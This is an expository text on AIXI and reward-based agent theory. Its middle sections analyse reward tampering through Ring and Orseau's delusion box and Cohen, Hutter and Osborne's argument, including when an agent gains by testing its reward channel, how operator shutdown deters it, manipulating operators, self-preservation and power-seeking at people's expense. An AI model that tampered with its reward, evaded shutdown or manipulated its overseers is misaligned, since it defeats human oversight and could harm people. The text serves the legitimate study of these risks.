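Hutter's 2007 article describes two machines that exchange actions and percepts. Either could be the agent until he splits the percept into an observation and a reward. He splits it because people will eventually be the environment the agent communicates with, and they will want to tell the agent what is good and what is wrong, not the other way round. He adds that the agent can still become more intelligent than the people who reward it. They can also learn from the agent, but nothing forces them to.

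The same article mentions a difficulty with this plan, which is that a sufficiently intelligent agent may increase its rewards by manipulating or threatening its human teachers. Hutter regards this as a problem with any intelligence superior to people, not just AIXI.

The design combines three assumptions that are easy to run together:

- A sum of rewards can express the goal.
- The reward arrives as part of the percept.
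- The agent maximizes the reward itself, rather than whatever the reward was meant to measure.

AIXI by definition treats its reward as the goal, not as evidence about whether some other goal has been met. Suppose a supervisor wants clean rooms and every evening sends a cleaning robot the number of rooms that are clean. A robot that treated each number as evidence about the rooms would gain nothing from a forged number, but to a robot that treated the number as the goal, as AIXI does, a forged 10 would be as good as ten clean rooms. This is true even if the sum of the numbers describes the supervisor's goal perfectly and they have reached the robot without error for years.

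### Which goals a sum of rewards can express

The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed what he called the reward hypothesis: everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a numerical signal that the agent receives. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list it as one of three dogmas that have shaped the field. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions under which it holds. They describe a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over finite histories, and their first four conditions are those of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which also justified AIμ's use of averages:

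1. Completeness: the ranking compares any two distributions, if only to call them equally good.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: mixing A and B with the same third distribution, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

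Bowling and colleagues turn the theorem's utility function u into rewards by paying the agent in each cycle for the change in u. This reward may depend on the whole history. Many reinforcement learners use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step and requires a fifth condition. Placing the same step t before two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. The utility of a step t followed by a history h is then u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h), so utility is a discounted sum of rewards in which the discount can vary from step to step.

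Some simple goals fail the fifth condition. Suppose an agent makes two choices, each 1 or 2, and the second should differ from the first. With a Markov reward, "1 then 2" can beat "1 then 1" only if 2 earns more reward than 1 in the second step, but "2 then 1" can beat "2 then 2" only if 1 earns more than 2 in that same step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that there are tasks no Markov reward can express, and gives efficient algorithms for recognizing them.

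AIXI doesn't have this limitation, because a program that computes percepts can use the full history. For example, it can give a reward of 1 if the second choice differs from the first. More generally, with a finite lifetime m, the environment can give zero reward until cycle m and then give the utility u of the complete history, rescaled to between 0 and 1. If u is computable, AIXI's reward can therefore express any ranking that meets the first four conditions, although in this version the agent learns nothing about its goal until the last cycle. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* cautions that results on the reward hypothesis typically rest on Markov assumptions that don't apply to AIXI's setting, but deriving a history-dependent reward from the first four conditions doesn't require those assumptions.

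AIXI also can't pursue goals that violate independence. Bowling and colleagues give the example of maximizing one expected total while keeping another above a limit. For instance, a courier might want to make as many deliveries as possible, provided that the expected change in the fuel reserve isn't negative.

| Plan | Expected deliveries | Expected change in fuel | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | yes |
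| B | 3 | −1 | no |
| C | 0 | +1 | yes |
| Coin toss between A and C | 0.5 | +0.5 | yes |
| Coin toss between B and C | 1.5 | 0 | yes |

The courier prefers A to B, but prefers the coin toss that includes B to the one that includes A. No reward function can reproduce this ranking, because the expected sum of rewards for a coin toss is the average of the expected sums for its two plans.

Penalizing variance causes the same trouble. If an agent subtracts three times the variance from its expected total, a certain 2 is worth 2 and a certain 0 is worth 0, but an even chance of either is worth 1 − 3 = −2. Bowling and colleagues discuss a different case with a variance penalty, in which the agent should offset an earlier random reward. They conclude that a richer record of the past is enough to repair that case, and it is, but it doesn't repair this one.

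Whether goals like these count against the hypothesis depends on whether one accepts independence as a requirement of rationality. Either way, the result is only about whether a suitable reward function exists. It doesn't guarantee that the number in the agent's percept will keep matching that function. Bowling and colleagues let the goal belong to a designer, who may observe more than the agent does. The designer's judgement then has to reach the agent through some channel, which the agent may be able to influence.

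### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model such influence with a "delusion box" that sits between the agent and an inner environment. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action for the inner environment and a small program for the box. The box runs this program on the inner environment's output and passes the result to the agent. At first the program leaves the output unchanged. The box and the inner environment together form an environment in the sense of the earlier sections, so AIXI's definition covers this case without change.

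An agent that maximizes reward can program the box to replace every reward with 1. Let p be the probability that it gives to the existence of a box, and r̄ its expected reward per cycle without using one. Using the box is worth more than p per cycle, even if the agent earns nothing when there is no box. Not using it is worth less than p · r̄ + (1 − p), even if the agent earns the maximum whenever there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

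p > 1/(2 − r̄).

For r̄ = 0.5, the bound on p is 2/3. This bound is conservative. If honest work gave a reward of 0.5 whether or not there was a box, any p above 1/2 would be enough.

Ring and Orseau compare this agent with three others. The first has a one-time goal, such as seeing a certain sequence of observations, and each cycle of delay halves the goal's value. Suppose the box can display the shortest sequence that satisfies the goal in 3 cycles, while ordinary means take 10. Programming the box to show the sequence is worth at least p · 2^(−3), and the ordinary route is worth 2^(−10), so the agent uses the box if p exceeds 2^(−7), or 1/128.

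An agent that maximizes its number of correct predictions also uses the box, because it can program the box to give a constant output and then predict that output perfectly. It doesn't need to know its environment in detail first. The environments with a box have more weight together than any one of them, so the agent makes fewer mistakes before learning that there is a box than before learning exactly how the inner environment works.

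Only the knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many candidate environments as possible, behaves as intended. It can use percepts it has programmed itself to confirm that there is a box, but not to learn anything more about the inner environment. Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal version of this agent, which already knows how its environment works, will not use the box consistently, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

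They call these conclusions arguments rather than theorems. They also assume that the agent has already explored enough to consider a box likely, so the arguments don't show how quickly it would find one.

### Would AIXI protect itself from its own tampering?

In a 2007 article, Hutter considered the case where reward serves the agent's survival and no people supply it. AIXI might then hack into its reward feedback, but he thought it would probably resist, because hacking is unlikely to help it survive in the long run. He compared this to most people's avoidance of hard drugs.

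But survival matters to AIXI only because it allows further rewards. If work yields a reward of 0.5 per cycle for 100 cycles and tampering yields 1 per cycle, tampering is worse only if the agent then survives for fewer than 50 cycles. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect. As Ring and Orseau point out, a reward-maximizing agent that uses the box need not lose its ability to reason or observe, because it can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of the percept intact. The agents that seek a goal or correct predictions have to replace their observations, so they can no longer observe the world.

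Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's program. In a special case, the only alternative program is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box's output to 0. The optimal reward-maximizing agent gets a reward of 1 from the box while its original program is running, and 0 otherwise. It therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its program. Tampering with the reward doesn't conflict with self-protection here, so the agent does both.

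### Two explanations for the same rewards

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne ask how an agent would discover that it can tamper with its reward. Cohen explains the assumptions behind their argument one at a time in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, and he and Hutter summarize the argument in an article in The Decoder.

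Their example is a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The box is always right, so the example leaves out the ordinary problem of measuring the wrong thing. Two hypotheses fit all the agent's past rewards:

- The reward is the number on the box.
- The reward is the number the camera sees.

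Cohen calls the first the distal model and the second the proximal model. Their predictions differ only when something comes between the box and the camera. The agent can test them by holding up a piece of paper with another number on it in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. From then on, the agent maximizes the number the camera sees.

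In the interview, Cohen divides the argument into six assumptions. The last column applies them to AIXI.

| | Assumption | For AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people do. | True by definition if the hypotheses are computable |
| 2 | It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. | True by definition, through expectimax |
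| 3 | The distal model doesn't start out far more plausible than the proximal one. | Depends on the lengths of the programs |
| 4 | Testing the difference costs little. | Depends on the environment and the lifetime |
| 5 | The agent's actions make it possible to gain lasting control over its reward. | Depends on the environment |
| 6 | An advanced agent can beat a weaker one in a game that it is possible to win. | Depends on what AIXI has learned |

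Cohen and Hutter conclude that an agent that controls the camera would compete with people for all usable energy, because it could always use more to make a future interruption less likely, whether from asteroids, cosmic rays or people. If the agent won, it would leave people no energy to live on. The first four assumptions support the argument only up to the test, and the rest depends on the fifth and sixth.

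### When the test pays

Suppose work pays 0.5 per cycle. The agent gives the proximal model a weight of 0.1 and the distal model 0.9. It can spend one cycle on a test, which pays nothing. If the proximal model is true, the agent can then get a reward of 1 in every remaining cycle. Otherwise it goes back to work. With a lifetime of m cycles, working throughout is worth 0.5m, and testing first is worth

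(0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0.5) · (m − 1) = 0.55(m − 1).

The test and working are worth the same for m = 11, and the test is worth more for any longer lifetime. With m = 100, for example, the test is worth 54.45 and working is worth 50. AIξ tried the uncertain button because of the same calculation, which doesn't require the agent to have any special interest in tampering.

If the proximal model has weight p, the test is worthwhile for lifetimes above 1 + 1/p cycles. In AIXI's mixture, p depends on how many more bits the proximal program needs than the other program, since both fit the history equally well. Three extra bits give it one-ninth of their combined weight, so the test is worthwhile for lifetimes of 11 cycles or more. With twenty extra bits, the lifetime must exceed a million cycles. Cohen gives an example in which one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and the agent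 maximizes only its next five rewards. This agent shouldn't test, because the formula requires a lifetime of about a billion cycles.

A discount can also make the test not worth running. With weights γ^t and no last cycle, the test is worthwhile only if γ is above 10/11, or about 0.91.

So far, nobody in the example has responded to the test. Suppose the operators notice it and permanently switch the agent off with probability q, whichever model is true. The value of testing falls to (1 − q) · 0.55(m − 1). If q is at least 1/11, testing isn't worthwhile for any lifetime. Cohen likewise expects that an agent will be switched off if it visibly tampers and can't prevent a shutdown, which makes such tampering a poor plan for long-term reward. An agent that can secure its reward against the operators doesn't face that risk, so even the decision to test depends on how much power the agent is assumed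 to have.

### Where the assumptions can fail

Cohen names several exceptions. A chess program violates the third assumption, because the hypothesis that reward comes from winning is far simpler than one about a planet, a computer and the people who run it. It would also be hard to design a test using only chess moves. Short-sighted agents violate the fourth assumption, because a test takes up a larger share of the time they plan for. Cohen has also designed a pessimistic agent that violates the second assumption. It judges each plan by the worst outcome among the hypotheses it still finds plausible, so it avoids unfamiliar plans.

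The fifth assumption fails if the agent's actions can't affect the outside world before its lifetime ends. Cohen suggests sealing the agent in a room with an operator, limiting its actions to text on a screen, and having it maximize only the rewards it receives before the operator leaves. The agent might still manipulate the operator into giving higher rewards, but it would have nothing to gain from events after the door opens.

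An interviewer proposes the more direct remedy of covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the proximal model can be amended to "the reward is what the camera sees, except when the operators press the button that marks a reward as invalid". The exception makes the program longer, which lowers the model's weight but doesn't refute the model. Cohen leaves open whether enough such exceptions could make the weight negligible. By the formula above, each additional bit roughly doubles the lifetime at which the test becomes worthwhile, so deterring a long-lived agent would take many bits.

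### Whether trained systems pursue reward

A more fundamental objection is that a trained system may not be trying to maximize reward. An interviewer raises it, citing Alex Turner's post "Reward is not the optimization target" and a follow-up, "Models Don't Get Reward". On this view, the training procedure uses reward to select some behaviours over others. The interviewer compares this to breeding from the best-performing dog in each litter instead of giving dogs treats. The dogs may become very good at the task without learning that anyone was scoring them.

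This objection doesn't apply to AIXI, which has no separate training procedure. Its reward appears in the formula that selects each action. The dispute is about whether AIXI is a good model of trained systems.

Cohen's main reply concerns agents that have to learn new goals as they go. An agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games needs some observation, such as the score, to learn what counts as success in each one. Whether or not we call this observation a reward, the agent uses it as evidence about its goal and may be able to tamper with it. Cohen also doubts that a system could become far better than any person at maximizing reward without trying to maximize it. Where others say a chess program just wants to win, he would say it is convinced that reward comes from winning. He considers the descriptions equivalent but prefers his own because it emphasizes how strong that conviction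 has to be.

The reply is less convincing for systems that stop receiving reward after training. In one example from the interview, a game character is trained with rewards for reaching a star, which is always at the right-hand edge of the screen. If the star later appears on the left, the character may keep running to the right. AIXI would keep both explanations of the reward in its mixture, reaching the star and reaching the right-hand edge, and drop the wrong one after the next reward. A trained system may have learned only to run right, and without further rewards it has no feedback to correct this. Cohen thinks this rigidity limits how capable the system can be. He may be right about tasks whose goals keep changing, but a system with a fixed task could still be very capable without pursuing reward.

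Human evolution is another counterexample, since it selected people for reproductive success, yet few aim at it directly. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and selects only on lives that people have actually lived. A training algorithm with a model of the world can also test behaviour in imagined situations, so it could, for example, correct a rule that served reproduction well until sperm banks existed. He therefore expects better algorithms to discard behaviour that fails to maximize reward much faster than evolution does. The two-hypotheses argument doesn't establish this prediction about future training methods.

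In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter accept the argument as it applies to AIXI. They consider it arguable that AIXI would seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose to give. They also note that leading AI systems are now trained mainly to predict the next piece of text, although reinforcement learning still plays an important role. They see both points as reasons to study agents whose goals don't have to come from a reward signal.

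## Agents that maximize utilities other than reward

AIXI's mixture and planning would work just as well if the agent maximized something other than reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* keeps both but replaces the discounted reward sum with a utility function u, which assigns a non-negative number to every whole history. The agent calculates u from its own record of actions and percepts, so percepts need not contain rewards.

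Wyeth and Hutter list several earlier proposals for a utility-maximizing variant of AIXI, including one by Alex Mennen in 2012. They add a general condition on u under which a best policy exists.

### A utility for every history

In AIXI's mixture some programs stop printing percepts, so u has to cover histories that end as well as histories that go on forever. Write P(h) for the probability that the interaction consists of exactly the finite history h and then stops. The value of a policy is

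V = Σ over finite h of P(h) · u(h) + the contribution of the histories that never end,

where the second part averages u over infinite histories in the usual way. All these probabilities together add up to 1. The utility-based AIXI follows the policy with the highest V in the universal mixture.

The perilous environment from an earlier section shows that this includes the standard case. An agent that always chooses action 2 receives exactly k rewards of 2 with probability 2^(−k−1). With weights of 2^(−t), those k rewards are worth 2 · (1 − 2^(−k)). If u is the discounted sum of the rewards received, V is

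1/2 · 0 + 1/4 · 1 + 1/8 · 3/2 + 1/16 · 7/4 + … = 2/3,

the same as before. But the designer can now choose a different utility for histories that end. If u credits a reward of 1 for every missing cycle, V rises to 4/3, which was the value under the Choquet integral. And adding a constant to u for all histories, including those that end, never changes which policy is best.

### Late events must matter less and less

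Some utilities have no best policy, as in the earlier example of a one-time payoff of 1 − 1/t. Wyeth and Hutter therefore require u to be continuous. This means that, for any infinite history, the utilities of all histories, finite or infinite, that share its first n cycles must approach its utility as n grows.

If there are finitely many actions and percepts and u is continuous, then for any margin ε there is a cycle n after which nothing that happens can change the utility by more than ε, whatever the history up to then. Suppose there were no such n. Then there would be arbitrarily long histories with continuations whose utilities differ by more than ε. Each history can continue in only finitely many ways in the next cycle, so there would be an infinite history whose initial parts all had such continuations, and u would not be continuous there.

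Two policies that agree for the first n cycles produce the same probabilities for those cycles, so their values differ by at most ε. As with discounted rewards, we can then build a policy that agrees with nearly optimal policies for as long as we like, and this policy is optimal.

A discounted sum of rewards between 0 and 1 meets the condition because rewards after cycle n can change the sum by at most Γ_(n+1). With weights of 2^(−t), this bound is 2^(−n), so the first ten cycles determine the utility to within 0.001. The one-time payment fails the condition because waiting leaves the utility almost entirely undetermined.

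A utility that assigns value to histories that end can also violate the condition. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 in every cycle, weighted by 2^(−t), and can switch itself off. Its utility is the weighted sum of rewards, plus a bonus of 1 if the history ends. Switching off after k cycles is worth 2 − 2^(−k), while never switching off is worth 1. The agent can therefore always do better by switching off one cycle later, so no policy is optimal.

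Continuity is sufficient but not necessary for an optimal policy to exist. Suppose the utility is 1 if the agent ever opens a certain door and 0 if it never does. This utility isn't continuous, because the door can stay shut for any number of cycles and then open. But if the agent can open the door in cycle 1, doing so is optimal.

### A goal that still refers to percepts

Suppose a guard agent receives one camera image of a gate in each cycle, and its utility u is the discounted number of images that show the gate closed. The agent has no reward signal to seize, but a photograph of the closed gate, held in front of the camera, produces the same images as a gate that is closed. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, which uses the delusion box, has a utility of this kind.

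Removing the reward signal also has disadvantages. A person who gives rewards can judge an outcome when it occurs, but with a fixed utility, the designers have to make every judgement in advance. Two actions and two percepts already allow more than a million histories of ten cycles, so the designers need a general rule. For the guard, that rule has to detect a gate in an image. The designers also lose a way to correct the agent if the rule turns out to be wrong.

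A utility over histories solves the problem of who controls the reward, but it doesn't make the agent care about the gate. Two proposals from 2011 and 2012 address the second problem. One lets the agent learn its utility, and the other defines utility on the agent's model of the world.

### Learning which utility to maximize

Daniel Dewey objected to reward as a goal because, as Hibbard (2011) reports in *Model-based Utility Functions*, an agent that learns from rewards will change its environment to get them whether or not it does what its designers intended. Dewey's alternative is a value learner, which is uncertain about the right utility function in the same way that AIXI is uncertain about its environment. It has a set of candidate utilities U and a probability for each one given the history, and it maximizes the expected value of

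u(h) = Σ over U of P(U | h) · U(h).

Suppose a cooking agent thinks that its guest wants soup with probability 0.6 and curry with probability 0.4. Each candidate utility is 1 if the agent serves the right dish and 0 otherwise. Making soup without asking has an expected utility of 0.6. If asking doesn't lower the utility and the guest answers truthfully, asking first has an expected utility of 1, so the agent has a reason to ask, even though nobody rewards it for asking.

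The agent's choices depend heavily on P(U | h), which someone has to supply. Suppose the agent burns every second curry, so that asking first has an expected utility of only 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.8. It could also ask a leading question to which every guest answers "soup". If P(U | h) is defined as though guests always answer truthfully, the agent expects a utility of 1 from the leading question and asks it. If P(U | h) is defined to account for how the agent asked, the answer carries no information, soup still has an expected utility of 0.6, and the honest question is better. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes such attempts to shift the evidence towards easily satisfied utilities from more direct self-delusion, in which an agent manipulates its percepts to satisfy a utility it already has.

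### Utilities defined on a model of the world

Hibbard proposes that an agent should first infer a model of its environment and then calculate utility from the model's internal states. He uses his dogs as an example. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they are doing according to his mental model of the house. A film may show him something else, but it doesn't change that model.

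Unlike AIXI, Hibbard's agent uses a single model, the stochastic program q that best explains the history after weighting by program length. Let z be a possible sequence of the program's internal states. The utility of a history is then

u(h) = Σ over z of P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z).

This is formally still a function of the history, because the history determines q. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) restates the proposal and points out that the function must therefore take the entire history as input.

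In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment has three hidden variables, s, r and v, each true or false. The agent normally observes s and v, but it can replace these observations with values it chooses. It gets a utility of 1 whenever its action matches r, which it never observes. In each cycle r takes the value that s had one cycle earlier, so an agent that observes s can always match r. New values of s follow a fixed rule with probability 0.99. An agent that replaces its observations of s can predict r from the rule for a while, but its errors accumulate and its guesses gradually become no better than chance, so the agent leaves its observations unaltered.

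Hibbard concludes from this example that such an agent generally avoids deluding itself because it needs accurate observations to estimate the states it cares about. He acknowledges that this reason no longer applies in a deterministic environment once the agent has a correct model, because further observations add nothing. He argues from two examples and doesn't prove a result for a broad class of agents. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* makes the related point that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the inner state of the world.

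The larger difficulty is writing u_q before anyone knows q. Hibbard proposes writing a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and having the agent look for a matching structure in the model it learns. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps learning in case a match appears later. He says this can't work in arbitrary environments but should work for agents that people build for the physical world.

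AIXI is meant for arbitrary computable environments, so the restriction matters. Two programs can print the same percepts for all actions and still have quite different internal states. For example, one might simulate a gate and a camera, while the other might store the images directly. The agent cannot tell them apart from any experience, so their relative weight, and therefore the expected utility, depends on the choice of universal machine.

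### Agents that seek knowledge

Some utilities need no description of gates or people. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) proposes an agent whose only goal is to explore its world as completely as possible, without rewards or a teacher. It uses the mixture ξ both to predict percepts and to define their utility. The two early versions are

- square: u = −ξ(e_t | h_<t a_t)
- Shannon: u = −log ξ(e_t | h_<t a_t)

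Both utility functions give higher values to percepts to which the agent assigned low probability. The expected Shannon utility over the possible percepts is the entropy of the agent's prediction, the standard measure of uncertainty, which is in bits if the logarithm has base 2.

In the two-button example, button A always gives a reward of 0.6. Button B always gives 1 in one environment, which has probability 0.4, and 0 in the other, which has probability 0.6. Pressing A has a Shannon utility of 0 because the agent is certain of the result. Pressing B has an expected utility of 0.97 bits, so a knowledge seeker tries it even if its lifetime is only one cycle. AIξ tries B only if its lifetime is at least three cycles. After trying B, the knowledge seeker knows its environment and is indifferent between the buttons.

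This works because both environments are deterministic. The next percept is then uncertain only if the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so every surprising percept rules out an environment. In stochastic environments, a percept can also be unlikely because it is random. Suppose a third button, C, displays the result of a fair coin toss, and the agent knows this. Pressing C has an expected Shannon utility of 1 bit, which is more than B's 0.97. C also has the higher expected utility in the square version, at −0.5 compared with −0.52 for B. Both agents therefore press C in every cycle, learning nothing from the coin and never finding out what B does. A screen of random static would have an even higher expected utility.

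*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that knowledge-seeking agents can fail to seek knowledge even when percepts aren't random. This can happen in deterministic environments that may stop producing percepts, unless the agents normalize the mixture's probabilities.

### One step of information gain

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, base the utility on the agent's beliefs about environments instead. The utility of a percept is the entropy of the posterior weights before the percept minus their entropy after it:

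u = Ent(w before e_t) − Ent(w after e_t), where Ent(w) = −Σ over ν of w_ν · log w_ν.

Suppose the agent can toss a coin that is fair in environment ν1 and lands heads with probability 0.9 in environment ν2. Each environment has weight 1/2, so the entropy of the weights is 1 bit and the mixture gives heads a probability of 0.7.

| Result | Probability under ξ | Weights of ν1 and ν2 afterwards | Entropy afterwards | Information gain |
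|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | 0.7 | 0.36 and 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| tails | 0.3 | 0.83 and 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The expected gain is 0.7 · 0.06 + 0.3 · 0.35, or about 0.15 bits. The Shannon utility of the same toss is 0.88 bits. The difference of 0.73 bits is the average entropy of the coin in the two environments, which would remain even if the agent knew which coin it had.

The expected gain also has a second form,

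Σ over ν of w_ν · KL(ν ‖ ξ), with KL(ν ‖ ξ) = Σ over e of ν(e) · log(ν(e)/ξ(e)).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the mixture's prediction is from that of ν. Here it is 0.126 bits for ν1 and 0.168 for ν2, and the average is again about 0.15. This form makes it clear why the agent has no incentive to seek out noise whose distribution it already knows. If every environment assigns button C the probabilities of a fair coin toss, the mixture does too, so every divergence is 0 and so is the expected gain.

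A single percept can have negative utility, but the expected utility is never negative. If the agent is 90 percent sure that it has the biased coin and then sees tails, its weights move to 0.36 and 0.64, and the entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.94 bits. Over a lifetime, the utilities add up to the initial entropy minus the final entropy, so with two equally likely environments the agent can gain at most 1 bit, whereas the Shannon agent can gain another bit from a fair coin in every cycle.

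Orseau and colleagues show that their information-seeking agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. AIXI may never learn this, as in the earlier example where it gave the right lever a 1 in 33 chance of releasing a pellet and never pressed it. The information-seeking agent would try the lever because one press is expected to yield about 0.2 bits of information. But even this agent can't settle every question. *AIXIjs* gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday, which no observation before then can refute.

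Orseau and colleagues also show that the agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. For this agent, a trap is a situation in which it can learn nothing more, whatever the reward. In the version of the button example where a bad B makes all later rewards 0, the information seeker presses B immediately, because B is the only thing left to learn about.

### Experiments in a small maze

*AIXIjs* compares the three utilities in a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. The agent sees only whether the four neighbouring tiles are walls. One tile is a dispenser that gives a reward with probability 0.75 per cycle, and the rest of the maze is deterministic. All the agents plan six cycles ahead by sampling. The table shows the mean and standard deviation, over 50 runs, of the percentage of reachable tiles each agent had visited after 200 cycles.

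| Utility | Agent models each tile separately | Agent knows the maze but not the dispenser's location |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 98.8 ± 0.9 | 77.2 ± 20.6 |
| Square | 86.9 ± 7.8 | 66.2 ± 27.4 |
| Shannon | 72.7 ± 10.0 | 65.9 ± 29.6 |

When the agent already knows the maze, it has nothing left to learn once it finds the dispenser. The information seeker then wanders at random, while the other two stay at the dispenser because its rewards are the only random events in the maze. Part of the information seeker's lead in the last column therefore comes from random wandering, and the lead is small compared with the variation between runs.

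The other column is better evidence, since the agent still has something to learn about unvisited tiles after it finds the dispenser. However, the program uses a simplified substitute for the entropy of the agent's beliefs. The Shannon agent also has a problem unrelated to noise. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) explain in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that the planner requires an upper bound on utility, but −log ξ has none, so they have to set one arbitrarily.

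Another test in *AIXIjs* places a tile that produces random percepts next to the starting point. The square and Shannon agents stay there and stop exploring, while the information seeker explores normally, as the theory predicts.

The square and Shannon agents earned more reward than AIξ, even though AIξ was trying to maximize reward, and this remains unexplained. Staying at the dispenser is good for both goals, but that doesn't explain why AIξ did worse. Giving AIξ's planner more than three times as many samples didn't help, and *AIXIjs* considers a programming error unlikely. The result doesn't contradict the theory, because AIξ is guaranteed to be best only on average over its prior, and only if it plans exactly. These agents planned only six cycles ahead, in a single maze with the dispenser in a remote corner.

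### Using curiosity to find reward

An information seeker's utility does not depend on reward. In a run shown by Aslanides and colleagues, it finds the reward dispenser early, ignores it and keeps exploring. BayesExp, an agent that Lattimore introduced in 2013, uses the same kind of exploration to gain reward. It normally follows AIξ's policy, but whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold, it follows the information seeker's policy for one effective horizon. The threshold falls towards zero over time.

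In the two-button example, if the environment where B is better has a weight of 0.01, a geometric discounter with γ = 0.99 never tries B. The expected information gain from trying B is about 0.08 bits, so BayesExp tries it once its threshold falls below that. *AIXIjs* cites Lattimore's proof that BayesExp is asymptotically optimal.

In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) prove that, under an assumption about the true environment, any agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in all stochastic computable environments will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. As with Thompson sampling, the danger comes from exploring traps. They propose an agent that instead explores by handing control to a mentor, with a probability that depends on how much information it expects to gain.

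## Complete histories compared with Markov states

AIXI conditions on the complete history, whereas most reinforcement learners use a state that summarizes it. A learner can return to a state many times, and most guarantees in the field depend on this.

### From the last observation to the whole history

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the action. If the agent observes the state directly, this means

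μ(e_t | h_<t a_t) = p(e_t | o_(t−1), a_t).

The rule p is usually stationary, meaning it is the same in every cycle. Chess against an opponent with fixed habits is an MDP whose state is the board position.

In a k-th order Markov environment, the next percept depends on the last k percepts and the last k actions, including a_t. An MDP with observable states has k = 1. The hotel shower has k = 2, because the water in cycle t depends on the lever in cycle t−1. If the guest's observation also included the lever's position, the shower would be an MDP. Hutter notes in *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (2009) that classical physics is roughly second-order, since the locations of objects at two consecutive moments give their velocities.

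In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), a hidden state s_t follows a Markov rule, and the agent receives only percepts that depend on it:

μ(e_1…e_t || a_1…a_t) = Σ over s_0…s_t of p(s_0) · p(s_1, e_1 | s_0, a_1) · … · p(s_t, e_t | s_(t−1), a_t).

Summing over e_t and s_t removes a_t from the formula, so a POMDP is chronological and belongs to the history-based class. An agent that knows p can keep a belief vector b, which gives the probability of each hidden state. After action a and percept e, the new belief in state s′ is proportional to Σ over s of b(s) · p(s′, e | s, a). The belief vector is a Markov state, but it can take infinitely many values even with only two hidden states.

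Every stationary k-th order environment is a POMDP whose state is the last k cycles. Any environment is a POMDP if the hidden state can be the complete history, so the class is restrictive only when the number of hidden states must be finite.

### A lamp, a wait and a door

For some POMDPs with only four hidden states, no fixed-length memory is long enough to act optimally. In one example, a lamp shows red or green with equal probability. The screen then goes blank, and in each later cycle a door opens with probability 0.1. Button presses before the door opens have no effect. The agent's next press after it opens earns 1 if the agent presses left for red or right for green, and 0 otherwise. The percept with this reward also shows the next colour.

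The wait has no maximum length, so for any k the colour may have appeared more than k cycles before the door opens. A learner that takes the last observation as its state is always in the state "door" when it chooses a button. After long experience it estimates that each button gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and more data do not change this estimate. It treats the effect of the forgotten colour as random and earns half of the rewards, while an agent that remembers the colour earns all of them.

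With the last k observations as its state, the learner still has the colour with probability 1 − 0.9^(k−1) and must otherwise guess.

| Observations remembered | Correct presses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 39 | 99% |

Making the memory ten times longer also creates many more states to learn about. A learner that remembers its own actions can get around the memory limit by pressing the matching button throughout the wait, but the environment still isn't Markov of any order, because the definition has to hold for every sequence of actions. AIXI doesn't need this workaround, because a short program can store the colour, and that program keeps its weight while programs whose predictions contradict the rewards lose theirs.

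### A Bellman equation without repeated states

The best value in an MDP satisfies the Bellman equation, here with a geometric discount γ:

V*(s) = max over a of Σ over s′, r′ of p(s′, r′ | s, a) · [r′ + γ · V*(s′)].

If we call every history a state, expectimax has exactly this form. In an ordinary MDP, the state on the left of the equation can occur again on the right, perhaps after several steps, whereas the history on the right is always one cycle longer than the one on the left. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, concludes that this rules out any learning method based on how often the agent visits a state.

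An MDP learner can estimate a transition probability by dividing the number of times action a led from state s to s′ by the number of times it took a in s. If each state is a complete history, the denominator is never more than 1, because a history never recurs. After the action is taken, the estimate is 0 or 1, and the agent will never need it again. Q-learning has the same problem. It estimates the value of each action in each state and adjusts the estimate after every visit, but the standard proof that these estimates converge requires infinitely many visits to each state-action pair.

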